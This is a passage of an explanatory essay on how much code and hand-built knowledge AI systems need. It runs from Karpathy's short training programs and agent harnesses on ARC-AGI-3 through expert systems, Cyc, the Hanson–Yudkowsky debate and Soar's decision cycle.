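$$N = 2Vd + Td + 12Ld^2,$$

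where $V$ is the number of tokens in the vocabulary, $d$ the length of the vectors, $T$ the longest text the model can read and $L$ the number of layers. The first term covers the token table and the last matrix, and the second covers the position table. Each layer has $4d^2$ parameters for attention and $8d^2$ for the feed-forward network. With $V = 27$, $d = 16$, $T = 16$ and $L = 1$, the total is 4,192.

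According to Karpathy, current large models have more than 100 layers and vectors of more than 10,000 numbers. With $d = 10{,}000$, $L = 100$ and $V = 100{,}000$, the formula gives about 122 billion parameters, and the program stays the same length. Current models differ from microgpt in their details. For example, many have mixture-of-experts layers, and most handle positions differently. But Karpathy says none of this changes the core algorithm.

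An earlier program of his, *nanoGPT*, works with models that people have used. Its model and training loop are each about 300 lines long. A guide to the code, *REPO · NANOGPT*, gives counts of 330 and 336, plus about 80 lines for generating text. The program can reproduce the smallest version of OpenAI's GPT-2, which has 124 million parameters, in about four days on eight graphics processors (GPUs). The model file can also load the largest version, which has 1.56 billion.

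Karpathy's nanochat, unlike those two programs, makes a chatbot. Willison (2025), in *nanochat*, puts it at around 8,000 lines, including the code for training, text generation and a web page for talking to the model. *Build a ChatGPT Clone for $100* (2025) gives about 8,300 lines in 44 files, or 334 kilobytes, an average of 40 characters a line. The user sets the model's size with a single number, its depth, and Karpathy wants any change to the code to work at every depth.

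| Program | Lines | What it produces | Training |
|---|---|---|---|
| microgpt | 200 | a generator of names (4,192 parameters) | 1 minute on a laptop |
| nanoGPT | about 750 | a copy of the smallest GPT-2 (124 million parameters) | 4 days on 8 GPUs |
| nanochat | about 8,300 | a simple chatbot | 4 hours on 8 newer GPUs |

Training nanochat for four hours costs about 100 dollars and produces a chatbot that can hold an almost coherent conversation. According to Willison, the model slightly outperforms GPT-2 after 12 hours of training. Fortune (2025) quotes Karpathy comparing such models to "very young children". He added that spending 1,000 dollars makes the model much more coherent and able to solve simple math and coding problems. The extra money pays for computation, so this improvement needs almost no new code.

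Line counts like these depend partly on style. *The Illustrated MicroGPT* quotes Karpathy saying that he cut microgpt from 243 lines to 200 by simplifying the part that calculates rates of change. One program can therefore be about a fifth longer than another without doing more.

### What the short programs borrow and leave out

A usable language model needs a lot of code whose only purpose is speed, which Karpathy calls "just efficiency." microgpt processes one number at a time and trains on 1,000 names in about a minute on a laptop. Suppose a name takes seven predictions on average, and training time grows in proportion to the number of parameters and the number of tokens. Training the 122-billion-parameter version on a trillion tokens would then take about 8 billion years on the same laptop. Like Legg's universal predictor, the short program is correct but far too slow to use.

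Other people wrote most of that code. microgpt computes its rates of change with a few dozen lines of its own. nanoGPT and nanochat import PyTorch, a numerical library that gives the same answer as microgpt's code for $ab + a$ but can also work on large arrays of numbers and run on GPUs. For the slowest steps, programmers write routines for particular chips. One such routine, FlashAttention, saves time by combining several operations in the attention step.

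All of this software runs on an operating system, usually Linux, whose kernel alone has tens of millions of lines of code. Much of the kernel supports hardware that no training run uses, so its line count overstates how much code a language model needs. Even microgpt, which imports nothing outside Python's standard library, needs an operating system and the Python interpreter.

Other parts of a commercial system have only a rough equivalent in the short programs, or none. The developers of a large model collect trillions of tokens of text, and they need software to remove duplicates, filter out poor pages and balance the subjects. They train on thousands of GPUs for months, so they need software to divide the work among the machines and limit rounding errors. Serving millions of users takes another set of programs, which group requests and manage memory. This software doesn't change how the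 model learns, but a mistake in it can waste millions of dollars of computing.

Developers turn a text predictor into an assistant in two further stages. First, they continue the same training on example conversations, which requires new data but no new algorithm. Then they use reinforcement learning, in which a person, another model or an ordinary program scores the model's answers, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely.

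When an ordinary program scores the model's output, developers must write an environment for each kind of task. An environment for fixing software, for instance, includes faulty programs, a safe place to run the model's changes, and tests that check the result. The amount of environment code therefore grows with the number of skills trained this way, while the core algorithm stays at 200 lines. Environments resemble hand-built knowledge in this respect, but they specify only what counts as success, and the model learns how to achieve it. Developers can avoid much of this work by using a second model as the scorer, but then the scores are only as reliable as that model.

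### Carmack's forecast

In 2022 John Carmack, the lead programmer of the video games Doom and Quake, said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that a program for artificial general intelligence (AGI) would probably take "tens of thousands of lines of code, not millions". He said one person could conceivably write that much, unlike a new web browser or operating system. He expected fewer than six key insights to be missing, each short enough to write on the back of an envelope. He assumed a large supply of GPUs and publicly available data. People would then educate the system until it could do anything a remote worker does through a computer.

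At 40 characters a line, 10,000 to 100,000 lines of code is 0.4 to 4 megabytes. Kurzweil estimated a million lines based on the genome, which is 10 to 100 times as many.

If only the project's own code counts, Carmack's range looks reasonable. nanochat, largely one person's project, covers every stage from raw text to a working chatbot in fewer than 10,000 lines. If five more insights were needed and each took a thousand lines, the total would be about 13,000. The main reason to doubt this range is that nanochat's chatbot falls far short of general competence. Developers of stronger models also write their own software for data, large-scale training and reinforcement learning, which could push the total well past 100,000 lines.

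Carmack also had a different kind of system in mind. He objected that the networks of 2022 only turned an input into an output, whereas a living being keeps learning throughout its life. A language model's weights normally stay fixed while people use it, so the short programs above don't show how many lines his system would need. He criticized Gato, a DeepMind model that plays many Atari games, partly because the method relied on a reward function people had written by hand for each game. By that standard, a model that needs a new environment for each skill is not yet the general learner he predicted, even if its core program is short.

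The forecast is far too low if borrowed code counts too. Training requires an operating system, which Carmack gave as an example of a program too long for one person to write. Telmo Menezes raised this objection in Clark's *The code for AGI will be simple* (2022), a mailing-list discussion of the interview. He partly agreed with Carmack, but pointed out that a few lines of modern Python draw on decades of work by earlier programmers, and asked how many lines the Linux kernel has.

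Carmack was clearly talking about new code, since he was considering what an individual could write and assumed the GPUs were already there. Counting only new code seems right for predicting how much work remains.

### The program around the model

A trained model only continues a text. For a job with many steps, developers run it inside an ordinary program called a harness. The harness sends the model instructions, a description of the task and a list of tools it can call, such as a command to run a file. If the model's reply contains a tool call, the harness runs the tool, adds the output to the text and sends the longer text back to the model. It repeats this until the model's reply indicates that the task is finished.

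This loop takes only a few dozen lines of Python. Practical harnesses are longer because they also handle errors, permissions and conversations too long for the model to read at once. *Andrej Karpathy talks about "Claws"* (Willison, 2026) describes a type of agent program that adds scheduling and some memory that persists between jobs. Karpathy noted that one of the smaller examples, NanoClaw, has a core engine of about 4,000 lines, roughly half the length of nanochat. Those lines only organize the work of a model that another developer has already built, and don't train one.

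The choice of harness can greatly change a model's results. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions, so the player must work out both the rules and the goal. The score depends on how many actions the player needs compared with people. In September 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation, which produces the test, ran OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on it with two harnesses. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the Standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface and carries over only the notes the model saves from one step to the next. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that OpenAI designed for its own models. It preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and shortens long conversations by replacing older material with a summary, a method called compaction.

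The model's best score was 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter. Those two runs used different settings for how much the model reasons before it answers, but the gap is large at every setting:

| Reasoning effort | Standard: score | Standard: cost (thousand dollars) | Provider Adapter: score | Provider Adapter: cost (thousand dollars) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| max | 62.7% | 26.1 | 98.6% | 17.3 |
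| xhigh | 59.3% | 37.3 | 98.4% | 18.1 |
| high | 54.8% | 40.7 | 99.9% | 18.8 |
| medium | 38.6% | 48.1 | 98.4% | 19.3 |
| low | 17.5% | 38.2 | 98.0% | 21.3 |
| none | 35.2% | 49.8 | 96.7% | 23.5 |

More reasoning generally helped with the Standard harness, although the low setting did worse than no reasoning at all. It made almost no difference with the Provider Adapter. This is plausibly because a model without its earlier reasoning has to work the game out again at each step, and more reasoning effort partly makes up for the loss. The Provider Adapter runs also used 49% fewer tokens on the combinations of game and setting that both harnesses solved, so their higher scores didn't come from more computation.

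### More code or better memory

An experiment two months earlier helps explain the gap. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) examines why an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored low. The official harness at that time discarded the model's private reasoning, including its plans, after every action. It kept a record of past moves with brief notes, but deleted the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters, so the model gradually lost its record of what it had tried.

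OpenAI's staff changed two settings so that the model kept its private reasoning and used compaction instead of deletion. Its score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as many output tokens. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48%. The company has an interest in a higher score and doesn't report how much each setting contributed, but ARC Prize's own runs with the newer model are consistent with this improvement.

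Very little of this gain required new code in the harness. For GPT-5.6, keeping the reasoning only required sending back the previous response's identifier. The software that stores the reasoning and writes the summaries runs on OpenAI's servers, so counting the harness's lines leaves it out, just as counting nanochat's lines leaves out PyTorch. That software is general-purpose and contains nothing about the rules of any game. OpenAI also trains its models with their reasoning retained, so the Standard harness tested the model in conditions it hadn't been trained for.

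François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, distinguishes harnesses of this general kind from ones that developers build to beat a particular test. In The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he accepts settings that are available to every user and that nobody developed for ARC-AGI-3, but rules out harnesses that contain knowledge of the test's format. This matters for measuring size because such harnesses add hand-built knowledge to the system, so its score reflects what the programmers knew about the games as well as what the model can do.

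Two companies report even larger gains with another model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, which scored about 30% with ARC Prize's harness. Strands Agents reports 99.95% with a published agent loop and basic tools for running commands, searching text and editing files. NVIDIA reports 100% with its own agent system, AVO. These are the companies' claims about their own products, and the scores may not be for the same games as the 30%. The choice of games could matter, since GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% and 13.3% on different sets under the official harness, but it alone is unlikely to explain gaps this large. The tools also let the model keep notes in files and run programs, which compaction doesn't.

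Extra machinery doesn't always help. ARC Prize (2026) describes a prize-winning entry in its ARC-AGI-3 competition, built on a template for OpenAI's smaller gpt-oss-120b. The entry's best run switched off all the machinery the entrant had added. This is a single case with a much weaker model, and none of these comparisons varied the length of a harness while keeping its memory and tools the same. The evidence so far suggests that the information a model receives and the tools it can use matter more than the number of lines of code.

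The model can also write the missing code itself. ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra in a third harness, PRO-LONG, which let it run programs in an isolated environment. For one maze game, the model wrote separate programs to find routes, handle combat, deal with patrolling guards and check its predictions against what happened on the screen. In some longer runs, it built a small software library for a single game. None of this code adds to the system's code size, because people didn't write it. In an older kind of AI system, programmers would have had to write those rules for every game.

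## Building knowledge in by hand: expert systems and Cyc

One of the oldest plans for AI was to write everything a machine needs to know into it by hand, and Alan Turing estimated early on how long that might take. His test for a machine was the imitation game, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Turing (1950) cited estimates of the brain's storage from $10^{10}$ to $10^{15}$ binary digits and leaned toward the lower ones. He thought visual memories took up most of this storage, and said he would be surprised if a machine needed more than $10^9$ digits to play the game well, at least against a blind opponent. That is 125 megabytes, the same as Landauer's much later figure for an adult's memory and half of Turing's figure for the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*.

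Turing produced about a thousand digits of program a day. At that rate, he calculated, about 60 people could finish the job in 50 years if they never threw anything away. (They would have to work every day. With 250 working days a year, they would produce only 750 million digits.) He wanted a faster method, so he suggested programming a child's mind and then educating it. He hoped a child's brain contained so little mechanism that it would be easy to program. Karpathy's short training programs are close to this plan. Turing also mentioned a version in which the child machine starts with a complete system of logic, and definitions and propositions fill most of its memory. For several decades, many AI researchers worked on something like this version and wrote most of the propositions themselves.

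### How an expert system reaches a conclusion

An expert system is a program that answers questions in one specialty by applying rules that its builders collected from human experts. The rules make up its knowledge base. A separate program, the inference engine, applies them to the facts of a particular case. Suppose a system for diagnosing cars contains two rules:

- Flat-battery rule: if the lights are dim and the engine does not turn over, then the battery is flat.
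- Replacement rule: if the battery is flat and more than five years old, then replace it.

The inference engine can work in either direction. Forward chaining starts from the facts. If the user reports dim lights, a car engine that does not turn over and a six-year-old battery, the flat-battery rule applies, and the program adds "the battery is flat" to its facts. Now the replacement rule applies too, so the program recommends a new battery. Backward chaining starts from a possible conclusion. To decide whether to replace the battery, the program finds the replacement rule, which depends on whether the battery is flat. It then finds the flat-battery rule and asks the user about the lights and the car engine.

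R1, which Digital Equipment Corporation used to put together computer orders, chained forward. Mycin, a medical program, chained backward. In both, the engine simply tried every rule that might apply, and the list of rules it had used served as an explanation of the answer. (Soar and similar programs also run on if–then rules, as one part of a larger design.)

The same simple engine can serve any specialty, so nearly all the work goes into the rules. In *On the Thresholds of Knowledge*, Lenat and Feigenbaum (1987) generalized this experience into the Knowledge Principle. It holds that a system performs a difficult task well mainly because of its specific knowledge about that task, including facts, concepts, methods and rules of thumb. General methods apply to any task, but they leave far too many possibilities to search. Lenat and Feigenbaum also proposed that intelligent behavior does not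 require a sophisticated control program that researchers had yet to discover. They expected the code to stay small and the hand-built knowledge to become large.

Their main example was Dendral, a program that Feigenbaum and others built at Stanford to work out the structure of molecules from laboratory measurements. One problem concerned a compound with 20 carbon atoms, 43 hydrogen atoms and one nitrogen atom. The number of structures the program had to consider fell as its builders added each kind of knowledge:

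| Knowledge added | Candidate structures left |
|---|---|
| Limits of three-dimensional space | 42,867,912 |
| Number of bonds each atom can form | 14,715,814 |
| Rules of thumb for reading a mass spectrum | 1,284,792 |
| Basic principles of chemistry | 1,074,648 |
| Rules for reading a nuclear magnetic resonance (NMR) spectrum | 1 |

Matching the gain from the chemists' rules with hardware alone would take about 43 million processors searching in parallel. But most of the reduction comes in the last row, where the program uses NMR rules, and these require an NMR measurement of the compound. That step therefore seems to have added data about the molecule as well as knowledge of chemistry. The example shows that a modest number of rules can replace an enormous search, but it probably overstates how much the rules achieve by themselves.

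Lenat and Feigenbaum thought that each added piece of knowledge improves a system more than the last until the system reaches the level of an ordinary practitioner, which they called the competence threshold. Beyond it, new rules mostly cover rare cases. Many useful tasks are so narrow that 50 to 1,000 rules are enough to reach the threshold, and the same number again takes the system most of the way to the level of a top expert. At 100 characters a rule, 1,000 rules take up 100 kilobytes, so these systems were tiny by any of the three measures of size. Lenat and Feigenbaum counted more than a thousand profitable ones by 1987.

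### From narrow experts to everyday knowledge

An expert system fails completely outside its specialty. Lenat and Feigenbaum give the example of a skin disease program that might diagnose measles in a ten-year-old car with reddish spots. People also run out of specialized knowledge, but they can fall back on more general knowledge. An engineer faced with an unfamiliar faulty circuit can use her general knowledge of electronics, or turn the device off and on a few times. She might also draw on her memory of fixing her car.

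Connecting many expert systems does not solve this, because each one contains simplifications that suit only its own task. A program for scheduling factory machines might treat a milling machine as a single unit that is either free or busy. If someone drills a hole through the machine's base plate, most people can see that the plate will still hold large parts but that small ones may fall through. The scheduling program cannot represent the hole. A thousand such programs would still lack general competence, because none was prepared for events like this.

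Lenat and Feigenbaum's answer was the Breadth Hypothesis, which holds that intelligent behavior in unexpected situations requires falling back on increasingly general knowledge and drawing analogies to specific knowledge from distant fields. Understanding language also seemed to require this breadth. In "The box is in the pen", the pen is an enclosure, but in "The ink is in the pen", it is something to write with. The two sentences have the same grammar, so a reader has to know the usual sizes of boxes and pens to tell which meaning is intended.

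They estimated that full breadth would take about a million frames, where a frame is a record for one concept with labeled slots for its properties. They had three estimates:

- 30,000 encyclopedia articles at 30 frames each makes 900,000.
- A Japanese dictionary project assumed 200,000 words, with one frame per word for each of a few languages.
- Minsky assumed that people form four long-term memories an hour until adulthood. Over 200,000 hours, that makes 800,000.

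The agreement is weaker evidence than it appears. Each estimate includes at least one guessed number, and Lenat and Feigenbaum's confidence in a million depended partly on excluding two methods that gave much larger totals, counting synapses and counting the pixels in mental images. They excluded these because nobody knew how synapses store memories or whether mental images have pixels.

They estimated that the work would take 200 person-years, 50 million dollars and about a decade. They also guessed that a system could manage with 20 to 50% of the million. After that, it would learn faster by reading than people could enter knowledge by hand. Once it had read everything people already knew, it would have to do its own research.

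This plan came from Lenat's work on two earlier programs. AM started with about 100 mathematical concepts and a few hundred rules of thumb for finding interesting new ones. It rediscovered ideas such as prime numbers, then stopped finding interesting new concepts. Its successor, Eurisko, could also invent new rules of thumb, but it eventually stopped making interesting discoveries too. Lenat concluded that both had started with too little knowledge, because a program learns new things by relating them to what it already contains.

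One could draw a different lesson from the same programs. Lenat and his colleague John Seely Brown argued in 1984 that AM worked largely because it represented mathematical concepts as short LISP programs. A small change to such a program often produced another sensible concept, but a similar change to a rule of thumb usually produced nonsense. On this account, AM stopped making discoveries partly because its representation was unsuited to the next step, which was to change its rules of thumb. A million facts about everyday life would not have fixed that.

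### How Cyc stores and uses an assertion

Lenat began Cyc in 1984. His staff went through encyclopedia articles sentence by sentence and wrote down mainly what the author had assumed readers already knew. From a passage about using coke to turn ore into metal, for example, they inferred that the coke and the ore were each worth less than the metal. They generalized this into a rule that the products of commercial processes are worth more than the materials that go into them.

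Every entry is an assertion in a formal language, CycL. In simplified notation, two of them might read:

```
(isa Socrates Human)
(implies (isa ?X Human) (isa ?X Mortal))
```

The top line means that Socrates is human. The bottom line is a rule, in which `?X` is a variable that can stand for anything. To find out whether Socrates is mortal, the program looks for a rule whose conclusion has the form `(isa ?X Mortal)` and replaces `?X` with Socrates. It then needs `(isa Socrates Human)`, which it finds in the knowledge base, and it can print both assertions as a proof. This is backward chaining again, but in a language that can express much more than the rules of a typical expert system. Lenat (1995) explains in *CYC* that the team gave up its original frames because they were awkward for statements such as "Austin is between Dallas and San Antonio", or for statements about what somebody believes.

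One general rule can replace millions of entries. Everyone knows that no mouse is a moose and no mouse is a trout, and with 10,000 kinds of animal there are about 50 million such pairs. Instead of entering them all, the staff can enter the rule that no animal belongs to two biological groups unless one includes the other. They then need only about one assertion per group to place it in the tree of life. Lenat describes the same saving for occupations, of which Cyc contained about a thousand. One general assertion and a thousand simple ones, such as "Surgeons are doctors", made it unnecessary to enter a million like "Surgeons are rarely masons".

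For this reason Lenat called the exact number of assertions a red herring. His team could have made Cyc look hundreds of times larger without enabling it to infer anything more. The counts below are only a rough guide to how much Cyc contains, though they still measure how much people had to enter.

Most everyday rules have exceptions. For example, you can usually see people's noses but not their hearts, except during heart surgery. Cyc's builders therefore treat most assertions as true by default and place each one in a context with its own assumptions, such as adequate light and healthy people. When assertions conflict, the program compares the arguments for and against a conclusion. Lenat's team had earlier given each assertion a numerical certainty, but this became unmanageable when dozens of people were making up numbers for hundreds of thousands of rules.

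MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) describes how Cyc flagged a possible case of insider dealing. An organizational chart showed that two people had sat next to each other several years earlier, and Cyc applied its rule that people who sit next to each other know each other. No one would think to write such a rule in a manual, and a program that only matched names and trades would have missed the connection.

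However, reasoning with so many assertions was slow. At each step a program can apply many rules, and most of them lead nowhere. Turing had foreseen this in 1950, when he wrote that the choices among them "make the difference between a brilliant and a footling reasoner". Lenat's team responded by writing special-purpose inference programs, each fast at one kind of problem. Cyc had two in 1986, about 20 by 1990 and eventually more than 1,100. By 2007 the team had found that the system ran faster with its most general reasoner switched off. This counts against the claim that a simple control program would be enough. Even if the special-purpose programs are a kind of knowledge, people still had to write them, and the code grew as well as the knowledge base.

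### Forty years of forecasts

Cyc grew much larger than Lenat and Feigenbaum had planned, but learning by reading never took over from entry by hand.

| Year | Approximate size of Cyc | Lenat's expectation at about that time |
|---|---|---|
| 1987 | still small | under a million frames would be enough, after about a decade |
| 1991 | over a million assertions | at 10 million facts, around 1995, it would learn more easily by reading |
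| 1995 | 1 million, in a new language | good prospects for reading and automatic learning within ten years |
| 2001 | 1.5 million | 100 million by 2007, with help from the public |
| 2017 | 24.5 million | the general knowledge was largely complete (2016) |
| 2025 | 30 million | (Lenat died in 2023) |

The 1995 figure represents about a person-century of work. Liu's 2025 history, *Cyc*, puts the whole project at about 2,000 person-years and $200 million. That is ten times the labor and four times the money forecast in 1987, and two-thirds of the 3,000 person-years in Turing's calculation. At 100 characters per assertion, Cyc's 30 million assertions take up 3 gigabytes, about 24 times the storage Turing thought the imitation game would need, but the project did not produce a program that could play it.

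The amount of knowledge that Lenat considered sufficient also kept rising, from under a million frames to 10 million facts and then to 100 million assertions. One frame can hold many facts, but the increase is probably too large for the difference in units to explain all of it. Lenat and Feigenbaum had said in 1987 that the only way to learn the right number was to build the knowledge base and see. But no result of such a test can clearly refute the idea, because if the system still can't learn by itself at 30 million assertions, one can always say that it needs more.

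Liu concludes that there is no evidence that Cyc has general intelligence. This may be partly due to secrecy, because Lenat's company, Cycorp, published little after the mid-1990s and did not test Cyc on public benchmarks. Outsiders also found Cyc hard to use. Stephen Wolfram, founder of the software company Wolfram Research, admired the project but never managed to use Cyc himself, as he writes in *Remembering Doug Lenat (1950–2023) and His Quest to Capture the World* (2023). Still, if Cyc could have taught itself by reading, Cycorp would have had a strong commercial reason to demonstrate it.

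The known uses of Cyc look more like expert systems with an unusually large store of background knowledge. After three decades of entering common sense, people still had to do extra work for each new field. In 2016 Lenat said most of the remaining knowledge to add was about particular fields such as finance and oncology. A partner company, Lucid, was then adapting Cyc to help the Cleveland Clinic find patients for medical studies. According to MIT Technology Review, this required new entries in the knowledge base and a new interface for doctors.

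### Hanson and Yudkowsky on the value of content

In 2008 Cyc became a test case in Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky's argument about architecture and content. Yudkowsky admired Eurisko but thought Lenat had wasted his time on Cyc. Hanson replied that Lenat had a plausible reason for moving from Eurisko to Cyc. Lenat had concluded from Eurisko that AI systems learned slowly mainly because they contained so little knowledge, and that researchers had spent too much effort on new architectures and too little on shared content. In 1993 Lenat and his colleague R. V. Guha had written that content was the bottleneck in achieving AI.

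Hanson accepted that Cyc's builders might have made poor choices about details, but he thought no other source of knowledge was as large, broad and well organized. He expected programs that could use Cyc to be feasible well before programs that could use ordinary human writing, because Cyc's assertions are much easier to parse than English. If knowing a lot was as important as Lenat thought, serious AI projects would presumably want to import Cyc's knowledge, even if they translated it into a different form.

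Yudkowsky doubted that Cyc contained knowledge in any useful sense. He proposed replacing all the English names in such a system with random symbols and asking what it could still do. The chess program Deep Blue would play just as well. In Cyc, `(isa Socrates Human)` would become something like `(G17 G204 G9)`, and he thought the system could then do little except perhaps count and apply some simple logic. He thought the English words only made the program seem to understand the world, because readers supplied the meanings themselves. He added that training a chimpanzee to hold up signs for "Paris", "is the capital of" and "France" doesn't amount to telling it a fact about Paris.

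A good reply to the renaming test is that if a system contains enough assertions about G204, only one interpretation may fit them all, just as a long coded message normally has only one sensible decoding. Language models strengthen this reply. They receive words as arbitrary numbers, and a model trained on text alone learns everything from how those numbers occur together, so symbols can be useful without a built-in link to the world. Cyc may have had too few connections per symbol, or no good way of learning from the ones it had.

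A stronger argument for Yudkowsky's side is that getting information was easy, but writing a program that could use it was hard. In 2008, hundreds of books could help a person become a strong amateur at the board game Go. Programmers could read the same books, yet no program played at that level. Another point against Hanson was that no large independent AI project had adopted Cyc's knowledge base, even though some of it had been available for free since 2001.

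### What each view implied for the speed of progress

The dispute over Cyc mattered to them because it bore on whether a single AI project might suddenly overtake everyone else. If intelligence depends mainly on architecture, a few new ideas could turn a weak system into a very strong one. Yudkowsky guessed that about ten major insights were missing, or perhaps only one or two. Since architecture takes up little space, a program might find the last of these ideas itself, rewrite its own code and improve within weeks or even hours. He also thought a 2008 desktop computer could probably run a mind as capable as a person's, so the program wouldn't need new hardware.

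If content is the bottleneck, a sudden jump is much less likely. Thousands of people would have to gather millions of pieces of knowledge over many years. A new architecture would start with almost none of this knowledge and couldn't do much until it acquired it. Hanson also expected AI systems to converge on similar designs, so that one group's improvements would spread to others. Progress would then resemble economic growth, with no single project getting very far ahead.

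Steven Byrnes, who estimated the neocortex's wiring at a few kilobytes, argues that the effort people must put into each new domain matters more to this dispute than size in bits. Suppose one system has 3 gigabytes of hand-built knowledge and another learns a terabyte of weights from existing text. The second system is far larger, so on Hanson's argument it should take longer to build. But if it can enter a new field without anyone writing new rules, it will probably spread through the economy much faster than the hand-built one.

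This objection seems right, because the labor of writing each entry limited Cyc more than its size did. Language models also require some of this labor, but writing a reinforcement-learning environment for a skill is usually less work than writing down everything an expert knows.

### What language models have settled

Yudkowsky was right on the narrow question about Cyc. Programs that learn from ordinary text came first, and they did not need Cyc's knowledge base. By 2011, Hanson had already conceded that Cyc might have too little content, or content of the wrong kind or format.

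Language models also overturned one of the main arguments for building Cyc. Lenat compared "The police arrested the demonstrators because they feared violence" with "The police arrested the demonstrators because they advocated violence". To tell who "they" are, a reader has to know something about police and demonstrators. Lenat wrote that statistics about words do not resolve such questions, and that people would first have to enter about a million axioms by hand. Language models trained to predict the next token now routinely handle sentences like these. Lenat and Feigenbaum had also listed "If only our neural net were big enough" among the hopes they expected to fail in the real world.

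The Knowledge Principle itself has held up much better. A language model can work out who "they" are only because training has stored something about police and demonstrators in its weights. Developers train these models on trillions of tokens of human writing, so Hanson and Lenat seem to have been right that a generally competent system needs a great deal of content. They were wrong about where it would come from. The main evidence on the other side is AlphaGo Zero, which learned, without studying human games, to play Go better than any person. Yudkowsky cited it in 2017 as a sign that accumulated human knowledge matters little. Hanson answered that his view had always allowed narrow programs to improve quickly without such knowledge, and Go, with its fixed rules and clear winner, is a very narrow task.

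Neither of them has clearly won the argument about speed. Hanson expected computing power and content to matter more than rare insights, and the growth of language models fits that well. No one has run a system as capable as the best of these models on a desktop computer from 2008, though this does not prove it impossible. But Hanson's case for gradual progress relied partly on content being slow to gather, and a training run now takes in more text in a few months than Cyc's staff could have encoded in many lifetimes. Content can therefore be essential without slowing progress much, at least while there is enough existing text to learn from.

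### The case for a curated knowledge base

Some researchers think that Cyc's approach still has a use. In *Doug Lenat, 1950–2023*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus calls the project neither a success nor a failure. He doesn't expect anyone to replace language models with Cyc, but he thinks AI researchers still have to get machines to represent common sense and reason about it, as Lenat was trying to do.

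Lenat and Marcus made the argument together in 2023, shortly before Lenat died. They pointed out that language models produce plausible answers that are not always correct, and that it is hard to tell why a model gave a particular answer. A system like Cyc can list every step of its reasoning and the source of every assertion it used, so someone can find and correct the faulty assertion behind a wrong answer. They proposed combining the two kinds of system, so that a language model supplies breadth and fluency while a logical reasoner checks the inferences.

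This is an advantage in work such as choosing patients for a medical study, where a doctor needs to see why the program selected each one. But a valid proof can still reach a false conclusion if its assertions are wrong or incomplete. In Cyc's early years, the program inferred that a bronze statue would still be a statue after someone melted it, because the staff had entered that bronze remains bronze when it melts but nothing about statues needing to keep their shape. The mistake was easy to find because the chain of reasoning was clear.

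In 2025 a group of AI researchers proposed a new knowledge resource like Cyc that many groups would build and use together. An open project would avoid the secrecy that made Cyc so hard to evaluate. Language models could also draft assertions for people to check, which might bring the cost of each entry well below the roughly seven dollars that Liu's totals imply for Cyc. The resource is meant mainly to make AI systems more reliable. The models that would draft the assertions already have broad competence without it, so general competence does not appear to require a large hand-built knowledge base, though one may still be worth having.

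## Cognitive architectures that combine many abilities in one program

Cyc's builders concentrated on facts and expected the program that used them to stay simple. Other researchers worked mainly on the program. They wanted a fixed set of mechanisms for memory, reasoning, learning and action that would serve any task once somebody added the knowledge. They call such a program a cognitive architecture.

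The psychologist and computer scientist Allen Newell did much to shape the idea. *Anatomy of a Task* traces the aim of finding a "single set of mechanisms for all of cognitive behavior" to his 1990 book. On this view, a chess player and a cook use the same mechanisms and differ mostly in what they know. An AI system would then need only one general program, which people could write once, and everything specific to a task would be knowledge.

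Newell and his students John Laird and Paul Rosenbloom began building Soar on this principle in the early 1980s. Laird (2022) explains in *Introduction to the Soar Cognitive Architecture* that Soar is written in C and C++, and that people who build agents with it write rules and facts in Soar's own language and never edit the underlying code. Laird does not give the length of that code, but it stays the same whether the agent flies a plane or plays solitaire.

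### One decision in Soar

Laird illustrates Soar's decisions with the task of building a tower of blocks. Suppose a robot's tower should have C at the bottom, then B, then A. B is already on C, but another block, D, is on top of A. Soar's working memory contains these facts and the goal. The agent's builders have also written three rules:

- Proposal rule: if a block is on another block and has nothing on top of it, propose moving it to the table.
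- Evaluation rule: if a proposed move would take away a block that is already in place in the tower, reject the move.
- Application rule: if the chosen move is to put a block on the table, send that command to the robot's arm.

Soar goes through the same cycle for every decision. It first copies new information from the camera into working memory. Then every rule that matches working memory fires, all in parallel. The proposal rule matches both B and D, so it proposes two moves, which Soar's designers call operators. The evaluation rule rejects moving B. When no more rules match, a fixed procedure compares the remaining operators and chooses D. The application rule then fires, and Soar sends the command to the arm. In the next cycle A is free, so similar rules can put it on B.

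Sometimes the rules don't settle the choice. Suppose there is also a block E on top of F, and neither is needed for the tower. The proposal rule now also suggests moving E, and no rule compares D with E. In Soar, this is called an impasse. Soar opens a substate, a separate workspace where it runs the same decision cycle to choose between the moves. There the agent can simulate the result of each move, if it has rules that predict them. Only moving D frees a block needed for the tower, so the substate produces a preference for D. The impasse then ends, and Soar deletes the substate.

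Before the reasoning disappears, Soar stores its result as a new rule, a process called chunking. It traces back through the rules that fired in the substate and collects the facts from the original situation that they depended on. These facts become the "if" part of the new rule, and the preference becomes the "then" part. Here the rule would make Soar prefer a move that frees the next block for the tower to one that frees an unneeded block, whichever blocks they are. The next time the agent faces such a choice, the rule fires at once and no impasse occurs.

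An impasse can also arise when no rule proposes an operator, or when no rule can carry out the operator the agent has chosen. For example, a robot might choose "fetch the stapler" and then work out in a substate that it has to remember where the stapler is, go there, pick it up and return. Soar uses substates in this way to handle planning and complicated tasks without a separate planning program.

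Chunking mostly makes an agent faster. It learns only from the knowledge the agent used in the substate, so it cannot by itself supply a fact the agent could not have worked out. New facts have to come from perception, memory, a teacher or a programmer. Soar also has memories for facts and for past experiences, and a form of reinforcement learning that adjusts numerical preferences between operators. But in 2022 Soar still could not automatically learn general facts, and an agent had to store each one deliberately.

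### How ACT-R, Sigma and OpenCog differ

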